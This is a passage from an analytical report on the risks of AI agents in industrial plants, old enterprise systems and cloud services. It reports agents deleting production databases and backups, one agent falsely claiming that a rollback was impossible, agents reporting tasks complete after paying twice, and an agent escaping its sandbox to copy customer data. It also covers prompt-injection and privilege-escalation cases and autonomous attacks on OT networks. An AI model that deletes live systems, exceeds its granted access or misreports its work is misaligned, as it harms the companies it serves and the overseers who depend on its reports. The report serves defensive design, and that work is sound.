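PLCBench placed its agents within reach of a PLC, whereas the consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether models could get that far by themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes an isolated test network in Chantilly, Virginia, representing a manufacturing plant. It contained hundreds of office and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in separate zones as in a working factory. The models received the boundaries of the network's segments, but no engineering documents, code or guidance on OT.

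The models achieved all eight goals that Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports the same figure, which measures the time to reach the control network, not the time to cause damage. In the final test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it after a person approved, as the rules required before any physical action.

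Existing defences, including firewalls, separate network zones and security software, slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another way. According to Pogorelec, they relied mostly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The main change was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists and days of effort. A plant that had changed its default passwords would presumably have been harder to attack, though the test does not show by how much.

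Booz Allen's eight goals out of eight and PLCBench's 31.3% measure different things. Zhou and colleagues counted every PLCBench run, including the failures. Booz Allen counted the goals that the models eventually reached, which shows that each goal was possible but not how often a model would succeed. The firm also has a commercial interest, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the factory test. In September, Booz Allen (2026) announced a product for countering autonomous AI attackers, together with a report on 18 American and Chinese models, which found that a leading model could carry out a complete network intrusion without human guidance. PLCBench, which university researchers ran, supports the general finding that agents can work out unfamiliar controllers, but it did not test the route in from the perimeter.

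In the Booz Allen test, a model found that a single SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. The attacker's agent had to break into that gateway, but a company might install its own authorised agent there from the start because it is a convenient place to reach everything from. Unless the company restricts the agent further, a single mistake or injected instruction could affect any of the 14 devices.

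Other tests in 2026 looked at how AI helps people attack controllers, a more modest ability than attacking them autonomously. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. A day later, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the situation as "not disastrous just yet".

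AI can also help defenders. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They finished in far less time than they would have needed without it. A plant could use such exercises to find weak points before an attacker does, provided it runs them on a simulation and not on its working controllers.

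### Attacks on real plants

A case in Mexico comes closest to the laboratory tests. In May 2026 the industrial security firm Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several government organisations. Pogorelec recounts that the AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to operational technology (OT). Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, though it did not invent a new kind of attack.

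The attackers who used AI-assisted scripting against Siemens controllers worked closer to the equipment, but people directed that effort. Neither case involved an agent reaching a controller on its own and changing a physical process, which the agents in the laboratory did.

Attackers caused physical disruption in 2026. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* describes a campaign against PLCs exposed to the internet. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, and some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their equipment by hand. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) also reports that utilities took systems offline and switched to manual operation.

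The published counts differ because some cover targeted systems or reported incidents, while others cover disrupted services. According to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota in the last week of July, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI. Pogorelec, writing in October, counts at least seven states in which attackers disrupted water or wastewater services over the previous six months, with loss of pressure and flooding. Pogorelec also mentions a British gas-turbine plant that attackers took offline for four days.

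Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that groups linked to Iran are suspected of the attacks on water systems, though TechRadar describes the attribution as uncertain. These incidents show that outsiders can disrupt a water supply through exposed controllers. They are not evidence of what AI agents can do, because no one can tell from a boil-water notice whether a person or a program chose the commands.

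The FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that attackers had run "SI-enabled campaigns" since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order tells US agencies to use for AI. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure organisations.

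Critical infrastructure is a category of organisation, however, and most such organisations have far more office computers than controllers. Stealing customer data from a water company's billing system is an attack on critical infrastructure, even though it doesn't affect the pumps. The FBI's sectors also include government and law enforcement. Its advice, as Skinner reports it, applies particularly to online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers can reach.

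The warning centres on ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing network security that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the tool automates the work from exploring a network to stealing its data, while people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents had occurred. A separate count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, most of which appeared after GitHub had stopped hosting the tool. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the count does not show how many attackers use ARTEX. The warning is good evidence that automated attacks now happen outside the laboratory, but it does not establish that any of them has had a physical effect on industrial equipment.

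According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI wants organisations to respond with automatic containment, in which software isolates an affected system without waiting for a person. There is a good case for this if an attack can cross a network in 16 minutes. If the software isolates an office laptop by mistake, someone loses an afternoon's work. But isolating or restarting a controller carries the same risks as any other command to the plant.

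*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defensive agent that decides whether to reboot a live process. It learned from 14 days of network traffic and bases its decision on six counts of network packets. If it misses an attack, the attacker keeps control of the equipment, while a false alarm interrupts a healthy process. A restart that is safe at one moment may be dangerous at another, and packet counts alone cannot show whether a tank is nearly full or a batch is half mixed.

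## Legacy enterprise systems: shared accounts, missing checks and repeated transactions

Companies keep many of their most important records on systems far older than their AI agents. A mainframe is a large central computer that banks, insurers and governments use to process transactions in bulk, often with decades-old programs. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs a company's purchasing, stock, payroll and accounts from a shared database. Other companies, like the wholesaler, have an old database that several programs use directly. An agent connected to one of these systems can pay a supplier twice or change someone's salary. A clerk can usually correct the record, but getting the money back depends on whoever received it.

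### One login for many people

When the wholesaler's application was new, employees signed in to it, and it signed in to the database under its own account. The application identified each employee and controlled what they could see and change, so the database only had to authenticate the application. This worked well until the web shop, the warehouse scanners and the supplier portal began using the same account.

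A shared account needs every permission that any of its programs needs. If the company connects an agent through it to answer questions about stock, the agent can also issue purchase orders, because the supplier portal uses the same account to issue them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that each tool call is an authenticated action under the agent's identity, within the limits of the agent's credentials. This is how the temporary clerk could get an order cancelled.

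The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries (May 2026), describes a more serious hypothetical case. A company lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off any alerts. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent's usual work, so the company is slow to notice.

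The agencies give this as an example of a confused deputy. The agent already has access to the financial system, so the attacker never has to break into it.

Researchers have produced a similar result on a real product, ServiceNow's cloud platform, which large companies use to handle IT problems, staff requests and similar work. The platform is much newer than a mainframe, but its agents can also act with more privileges than the person who influences them. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes tests in which a user with few privileges hid instructions in a data field. When a more privileged colleague's agent later read the field, it called other, more powerful agents, which could open restricted records and change data. This worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow confirmed that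 the agents were behaving as designed and updated its documentation to explain the settings.

### Permissions that cover a whole table

The wholesaler's supplier table holds each supplier's phone number, address and bank account. An agent that updates phone numbers needs permission to change the table. On an old database that permission often covers every column and every row, so the agent can also change the bank account that receives a supplier's payments. Many databases can limit a database account to certain columns, but the limits on a shared account would have to suit every program that uses it.

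ERP software often grants permission by transaction, meaning a named business function such as "change supplier". Employees may therefore be able to change records for suppliers they never deal with, and the company may tolerate this because people change records one at a time. An agent with the same permission could change thousands of records within hours.

In a 2025 test, ServiceNow's own security team persuaded an agent for routine staff requests to change employees' salaries, according to *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026). Cross's account relies on an interview that ServiceNow's technology chief, Pat Casey, gave to another publication. The agent was not supposed to change salaries, but it had access to a function that could write to the salary database, and nothing stopped it from using that function. Better instructions might have made the agent harder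 to persuade, but removing its access to the function would have made the change impossible through that route.

Read access can also cause harm if it covers too many records. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports an incident at WorkOS, which sells software to developers. An outside researcher was testing an agent built on ARTEX, the security-testing tool in the FBI's December warning. By the researcher's account, the agent escaped its test environment and reached WorkOS by accident. It first used the API of an internal sales tool on 25 October, and customer records were copied in bulk on 30 October. That day, WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database, traced them to the sales tool and removed public access to the tool.

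The harm was possible because outsiders could reach the tool's API and the tool could retrieve large numbers of customer records for anyone. Tighter permissions for WorkOS's own agents would not have helped, because WorkOS had not authorised this agent. A limit of, say, 50 records an hour would have made the loss much smaller and left most sales work unaffected.

### Checks that stayed in the screen

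If a clerk at the wholesaler types 400 pumps instead of 40, the purchasing screen shows a warning and asks for a manager's code because the quantity is ten times the usual order. In many old systems, such checks are built into the program that runs the screen. The database underneath checks little more than whether the quantity is a whole number.

An agent that writes directly to the database never runs the screen's code, so its order for 400 pumps goes through without a warning. An API may have the same gap if programmers wrote it for, say, the warehouse scanners and assumed the scanner had already checked the quantity. A well-designed API runs the same checks as the screen. The company can also have the agent operate the screen as a person would. That keeps the warning, but the agent may dismiss it, and the clerk who would have recognised an absurd order is no longer involved.

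An API can also lack identity checks. On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow disclosed a flaw that the security firm AppOmni had found the previous October. Companies could require employees to pass several checks when they signed in to ServiceNow's platform, such as entering a code from their phone. But some connections through the platform's API for outside chat services and other companies' agents skipped those checks. ServiceNow had given these connections the same fixed secret for every customer. Anyone with the secret could impersonate an employee by supplying that person's email address.

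AppOmni judged these two mistakes a fairly small risk on their own, since an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. The flaw became critical because ServiceNow supplied customers by default with an agent that could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, showed that an outsider could get the agent to create a new administrator account. The outsider could have done far less with an agent that could only create support tickets.

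MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report and later removed the agent. The company has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop. But such evidence could be hard to find. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs did not show whether the user was an impostor, so an investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address.

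### Payments that go through twice

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices. In 1% of cases, the accounts system records the payment but the connection times out before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives 100 errors and sends those requests again. The accounts system treats each one as new, so it pays 100 suppliers twice. If those invoices average £400, the wholesaler has overpaid by £40,000. The agent had permission for every request, and no single payment looks wrong.

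*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three possible states of a request after a timeout: it failed before it ran, it is still running, or it finished but the result isn't visible yet. Never retrying isn't a solution, because if a payment request failed, the supplier goes unpaid until someone tries again.

A careful agent can check whether a payment went through before it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents recover from such errors in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing, email and a database. When an action had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. At those rates, the wholesaler's 100 timeouts would cause an average of less than one double payment with a strong model and about 18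 with a weak one. Li had told the agents to do everything exactly once, and the weaker models did worse without that instruction.

Checking whether a payment went through often fails while the request is still running. The agent finds nothing and sends the payment again, and then both go through. The six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of these runs. Even the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%.

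Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent doesn't know whether it was lost or is queued to run in three hours. Until then, every check gives the same answer either way. An agent that waits two hours and pays again will be right if the request was lost but will pay twice if it was queued. Waiting longer helps only if the wait exceeds the longest possible delay. In Li's tests, when late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking prevented duplicates in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour prevented them in only 84%.

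This is a particular problem with mainframes, because some collect the day's payments in a file and process them overnight. A morning payment may not appear in the accounts until the next day. A check that returns old information may be worse than no check. The strongest models in Li's study duplicated 13% of actions that they had no way to check, but 28% to 31% of the non-repeatable actions that they could look up. They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but when they could, they tended to rely on the result even if it was out of date.

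The standard remedy is to give each transaction a unique key, which programmers call an idempotency key. The wholesaler's software would assign a key such as PAY-20817 before the first attempt and send it with every retry. The accounts system would store the key with the payment. If another request arrived with the same key, the system would return the original result without paying again. This works even if the first request is still in a queue, because whichever copy runs second has no effect.

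When Li changed the simulated services to support a key for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models chose correctly every time. Having ordinary software create the key and attach it to each request is therefore safer, because the model never has to choose.

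The company shouldn't rely on the agent to report duplicates either. Li found that agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. The wholesaler would probably discover its 100 extra payments only when an accountant compared the invoices with the bank statement.

### Why an old system may not support the key

To use such keys, the accounts system needs a field for the key in each request, a lasting record of the keys it has received, and a payment program that saves the key and the payment in a single step. If the program saved the payment first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would still pay twice. On a mainframe, this may mean changing a program that moves money every night and few current staff understand. With purchased ERP software, the vendor may have to make the change.

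Some old systems have a partial substitute. If the accounts system rejects a second invoice with the same supplier and invoice number, the invoice number serves as the key. This protects the wholesaler only if the database enforces the rule, because an agent using the API would bypass a warning on the screen. Sending final values instead of changes also helps. Adding 40 pumps to the stock twice leaves the count 40 too high, but setting the stock to 140 twice is safe unless the warehouse has sold some pumps between the two attempts.

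If the old system can't accept keys, the software between it and the agent can check whether the payment exists and retry only if it doesn't. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends this, but acknowledges that a small window for duplicates remains. Li's results suggest that the window can be large when requests are slow.

Where keys are possible, the same paper calculates them from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the software recalculates the key when it retries a payment in the next block, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. If the wholesaler owes a supplier two identical payments in the same block, the second may never go out. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems.

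Keys also expire. According to Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, a draft internet standard lets each service decide how long to keep them. Sharma studied automated payment systems that reprocess recent records after a crash. The longest delay before a record runs again is roughly the length of the outage plus the time needed to clear the backlog, which Sharma assumes is as long as the outage. On that assumption, an outage of about 12 hours can delay a retry until after the bank has discarded a key it keeps for 24 hours. Some retries would then count as new payments, even though the software had used the right key. Sharma ran 16 scenarios on real message-handling software with a simulated payment provider. All 16 went as predicted, and the second charges disappeared when the provider never discarded its keys.

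An agent could easily cause such a delay. If it stops on Friday evening and someone restarts it on Monday morning, it may retry payments that are more than two days old.

### Credentials that last for years

The web shop, the scanners and the supplier portal all store the password for the wholesaler's service account in their settings. To change it, staff have to update all of them at the same moment, and any program they miss stops working. Leaving the password alone is easiest, so it may stay the same for ten years, by which time many employees and contractors will have seen it.

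Adding an agent puts the same password in one more place. If the password leaks, the company can't block the agent without also shutting down the web shop. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time access, in which the agent receives permission for one task and loses it when the task ends. An old system that accepts only a fixed password can't offer this by itself, though a gateway in front of it might. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that some systems check an agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent can keep using a permission after it has been withdrawn.

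Many companies appear slow to revoke credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports the industry body's survey, which received 383 responses in August and September 2025. It found that 24% of organisations take more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak, and 30% take more than a day to assess a serious one. An agent that makes one payment every ten seconds could make 8,640 payments in 24 hours.

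Credentials can also remain after the agents that used them are gone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a trial project's credential may stay valid after the project ends. In the 2025 survey behind the Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), only 8% of respondents were highly confident that their older identity systems could manage the risks from AI and other software accounts. Most of these problems already existed with ordinary service accounts, and the report concludes that AI magnifies existing risks rather than introducing an entirely new kind of identity.

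The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a separate survey that asked about agents directly and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of the respondents, 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 65% had experienced an incident related to an agent. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The title slightly overstates the first finding, because an organisation that has discovered an agent now knows about it. Still, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see all their agents, so many of them had probably also found an agent they didn't know about.

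These percentages are a rough guide at best. Both surveys ran online and asked respondents about their own organisations, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more likely to answer. Two companies that sell identity security, Oasis Security for the 2025 survey and Token Security for the January one, paid for the surveys and helped write the questions. In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also published a survey for another security vendor, Zenity, in which 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey. With a random sample of 418, chance would normally move the 65% by only about five percentage points either way, so most of the 18-point gap probably comes from differences in who answered and what counted as an incident.

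## Cloud services: agents that can create, delete and acquire authority

Unlike many older systems, cloud platforms let an administrator limit a caller to one action on one named resource, such as reading a single folder of sales figures. The risk comes from how much a permitted request can do. A call that deletes a database may delete its backups too, and one command can remove the servers and network around it. A call can also give the agent new authority, such as a key to another service or a server with its own permissions, so the agent may finish a task with more authority than it had at the start.

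### Agents that deleted live systems

Software companies usually keep production, the live system that customers use, separate from the development and staging copies where programmers test changes. In July 2025, an AI software-development agent from Replit deleted data from the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, who was testing it. The agent was doing development work and should not have had access to production. A backup existed, and NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users could restore one with a single click. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that it worked.

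According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically and to develop a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also acknowledged complaints about the "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. If a freeze is only an instruction, the agent still has permission to delete.

At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a single credential could delete both production data and backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026 and says that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found a mismatch in some credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.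 It used a token it had come across, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this. The recent backups were on the same volume as the production data.

According to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had time to approve or stop it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the story comes from the agent's own explanation.

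An approval step did not prevent the loss of engineer Alexey Grigorev's production database in February 2026. Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a website, and managed the servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written plan. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, explains that the new site shared a Terraform setup with an existing course platform, so the agent had access to both. According to Fortune (2026), a configuration mistake on a new laptop then caused the automation to misidentify which resources were live.

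According to BestHub, Grigorev approved a command that the agent had suggested for removing some duplicates, and it deleted the course platform's database, network and servers. The daily backups were no longer visible either. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found a hidden copy and restored the database within about a day, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev later switched on deletion protection and set up additional backups. An approval request that named the live database would probably have been a better safeguard than one that showed only the command.

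The cause of a December 2025 outage at AWS is disputed. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times quoted an unnamed source who said that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* gives the reported length as 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, not AI. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and denied the Financial Times's claim of a second AWS outage.

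Both accounts point to excessive access. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays the newspaper's claim that the tools had the same permissions as human staff and that their work did not go through the usual approval. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but peer review of production access became mandatory only after the outage. Amazon's reply does not mention lost data or a backup. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but this is also a reason to narrow the role before giving it to an agent.

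These four accounts come mostly from the people and companies involved, and they don't show how often such deletions happen. The agents used access that somebody had already granted, even if by mistake. An agent can also cause harm by gaining new access as it works.

### How a new server can bring new permissions

Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to produce a monthly sales report. The agent is allowed to create servers and read one folder of sales figures, but it has no access to the payroll database. It requests a small server for two hours. The cloud platform confirms that the agent has permission to create servers and that the price is within budget, then starts the server.

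Programs on the server need their own identity to fetch the sales figures. The agent leaves the identity setting blank, so the platform attaches a default identity. Years ago, to save time, an administrator gave this identity access to every database. When the report program starts, the platform gives it credentials for that identity. The program can then read the payroll and delete the customer records, and so can the agent, because it controls the program.

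The request was valid at every step, and the agent may have intended only to produce the report. If it later deletes a table by mistake, the database log will probably show the server's identity instead of the agent's. Withdrawing the agent's permission to create servers would not help, because the existing server would keep running with its own permissions.

Default identities can have broad permissions. For example, Google Cloud automatically gives the default account for its virtual servers the Editor role, which it describes as highly permissive and advises customers not to use in production.

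### What AWS and Google Cloud check

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a server or service can take on. Giving a role to a server requires a permission called PassRole, which is separate from permission to launch the server. An administrator can restrict PassRole to particular roles and to particular services that may receive them. AWS gives the example of Alice, a user who is not allowed to use its file storage. If Alice could give a service a role that allows storage access, the service could open the files on her behalf. AWS therefore advises against letting a user pass a role with more permissions than the user has.

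Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* similarly lists permission to create the resource and permission to act as the service account as separate requirements. On either platform, the wholesaler could let its agent create servers but attach to them only an identity that reads the sales folder. That would prevent the payroll problem, provided the company sets up the rule and keeps that identity's permissions narrow.

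The second condition is easy to miss because an administrator can give an account more roles after attaching it to a server, according to Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources*. If someone adds payroll access to the report identity in March, a server it was attached to in January gains that access too, and there is no new attachment to check.

The attachment check also has exceptions. Some Google Cloud services used to let users attach accounts they had no permission to use. Google now requires the check, but the old behaviour remains in some organisations that relied on it. On AWS, some services create a default role for their own work, and users who do not name a role do not need PassRole for the default one.

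On AWS, a company should list by name the roles that agents may pass. Labelling the most powerful roles "critical" and forbidding agents to pass any role with that label is less safe, because AWS warns that this does not work reliably with PassRole. Google Cloud logs who attached an account to a resource, whereas on AWS an investigator has to find the role in the log entry for creating or changing the resource.

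Even a perfect attachment check covers only one identity on one resource. By itself, it does not limit the wholesaler's agent to a single server or stop the agent from holding two permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. It also does not apply to a key that the agent obtains from a different company.

### Checking what the agent received

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a second decision after the provider delivers the resource and before the agent can use it. A broker, software that sits between the agent and the provider, takes each request through six steps.

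| Step | What happens when the wholesaler's agent wants a server |
|---|---|
| Propose | The broker checks the request against the company's grant for this task |
| Reserve | The company's accounting system sets aside the money or quota |
| Dispatch | The broker sends the request, with a key that identifies any retry |
| Quarantine | The broker keeps the new server switched off or unreachable, and stores any credentials itself |
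| Resolve | The broker looks up the server's actual identity, network access and storage |
| Activate | The broker checks those facts against the policy and everything else already active, then gives the agent a handle |

The handle is a reference that works only through the broker, so the agent never holds the real credential. Each later action needs a single-use permit, and the broker checks the current policy again as the action takes effect. If the broker cannot establish some fact about the server, it must assume a safe upper limit or leave the server in quarantine.

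The reason for waiting until after delivery is that two servers can have the same order, price and receipt even though one has a read-only identity and the other an administrator's. A check that uses only those three facts can't distinguish them, so it will either allow the dangerous server or refuse the safe one.

The policy applies to all active resources together, which Zhu and Wang represent as a graph. The broker activates a new resource *x* only if the rule Φ is true of *x* together with *H*, the resources already active. For example, Φ may let an agent read customer records or publish to the internet but not both, whereas a list of individually permitted actions would allow both. Φ must also remain true when the company removes or narrows any permission.

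Zhu and Wang prove eight properties of this design. Paying for a resource gives the agent no authority until the resource is activated. Every usable resource traces back to a current grant, and the resources together stay within the policy. An agent cannot get around a limit by splitting an order among several account names, and a crash or retry cannot activate the same result twice. A refund does not free a place under the limit, because the refunded credential may still work. Changing the policy invalidates old permits, and the broker accepts an action only if an active resource allows it.

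The proofs depend on eleven assumptions. The most demanding is that every acquisition and protected action goes through the broker. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found, so a broker that handled only new purchases would have made no difference. The versions that Zhu and Wang tested exclude general command-line access and direct network connections, which coding agents often use. The provider must also supply trustworthy information about each resource. If it does, and the broker learns of changes promptly, the design can catch the report identity that gained payroll access in March.

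Zhu and Wang tested the broker on 60 prepared cases involving paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The broker accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker agreed every time. The checker also rejected all 89 deliberately altered records. Six simpler checks, such as one that considered only the price, accepted all 60 cases. The researchers had built the cases to pass those checks, so the results show that simpler checks can miss unsafe cases but do not measure how often real systems fail.

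A more realistic test connected parts of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tools to containers (isolated environments for running programs) on a local machine. Both safe sequences of calls finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. No AI model chose the calls, and the test used no live cloud provider.

The median time for a complete sequence was 2.0 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile was 3.6 milliseconds. These timings exclude storage, network traffic and the provider's response, so a real deployment would be slower. It would also need custom work for each provider. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published specifications and other sources for the 39 facts that activation requires, and none supplied them all.

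### Protecting the agent from the cloud itself

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that addresses a different threat. Omega is designed for cases where an attacker may control the cloud operator's systems, and where agents on the same machine may try to read one another's data. It runs the agents inside a confidential virtual machine, where the processor encrypts memory so that the operator cannot read it, and runs the AI model on a graphics processor with similar protection. It also produces signed evidence of which software, model and policy it used.

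Agents in Omega have no direct network access. When one calls a tool or messages another agent, separate software checks the call or message against a policy before sending it. The policy can restrict the destination, the function, its arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's permission. The wholesaler could allow requests for a server only if they name the report identity. But the policy checks the request, not the resulting server, so it would miss payroll access that someone had since added to that identity.

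Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on an agent with simulated tools. Without Omega's policies, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, depending on the kind. With the policies, none succeeded, although for one kind this depended on the user refusing a suspicious transfer. The researchers wrote each policy for the specific attack being tested, so the results show that suitable rules work, but not whether a company would think of them in advance.

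Blocking the attack did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. With the strongest of the three models, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions and 71.2% when malicious text was present. The policies raised the second figure to 81%. In the remaining cases, the agent failed to do its job, though it may have done no harm.

| Cost of Omega | Measurement |
|---|---|
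| Policy check for one tool call | 39.8 milliseconds, under 2.5% of the time for a model response |
| Time per agent step | On average 7% more than ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than containers |
| First verification of platform, model and agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds, mostly reusable afterwards |
| Verification of each input and output | About 0.2 seconds |
| Memory | 1.54 GiB more than containers |

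Each step took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with a separate confidential virtual machine for every agent. But the prototype lacked the hardware barrier that is supposed to separate agents from the policy software, and the researchers measured it without the secure start-up process. They estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Its security still needs testing in a complete system.

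The designs could work together. Zhu and Wang's broker must be free from tampering, and a confidential virtual machine could help with that. The broker could also inspect resources that Omega's policies do not check. A small company would probably gain more at first from separate production credentials and backups that its agents cannot delete, since those would have limited the damage in at least the Replit and PocketOS cases.

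### When a plant's supervision runs in the cloud

Suppose the waterworks moves its supervision software to a cloud platform. Ruth's screen gets its data from a rented server, and a gateway at the plant sends readings to that server and brings setpoints back. An agent with no permission to control the plant could create another server whose identity is allowed to send commands through the gateway. The plant's firewall would let those commands in because they would arrive over the connection the gateway already uses.

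Device management services can create a less obvious route. AWS lets customers write rules that act on messages from connected equipment, and a rule can call a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. AWS does not require PassRole for this, because the function has its own policy on who may call it. The function uses the role someone attached when creating it.

For example, an engineer might write a function that slows a pump when the pressure is high, and let any rule in the company's account call it. An agent with permission only to create rules could then connect the function to the wrong sensor and slow the pump for no reason. The engineer can prevent this by letting only one approved rule call the function, as long as the agent cannot edit that rule.

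Deletion also has different consequences when the cloud system supervises a plant. If an agent deletes the waterworks' supervision server, the PLC keeps dosing chlorine to its last setpoint, but Ruth can no longer see the readings or alarms. A thirteen-hour outage, which is a nuisance for a cost-tracking tool, could mean running the waterworks by hand all night.

Restoring the server from a backup would also restore its old setpoints. Suppose Ruth had lowered the flow through a clogging filter since the backup. If the restored software sends its saved settings to the controllers when it starts, it will raise the flow again. Staff would have to compare the saved settings with the plant's present condition before reconnecting the gateway.

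## How a resource-aware policy decides

An agent that may delete an old test file shouldn't necessarily be able to delete the customer database, even if both requests go through the same tool and login. A resource is the particular thing a request acts on, such as a controller setting, a database table or a cloud server. The term "resource-aware policy" has no standard definition, so this report uses it to mean access rules that depend on how critical the resource is, its current state, who owns it and whether the action can be undone, as well as on who is asking. Security engineers would usually classify such rules as attribute-based access control, which decides each request from recorded facts about the caller, the resource and the circumstances.

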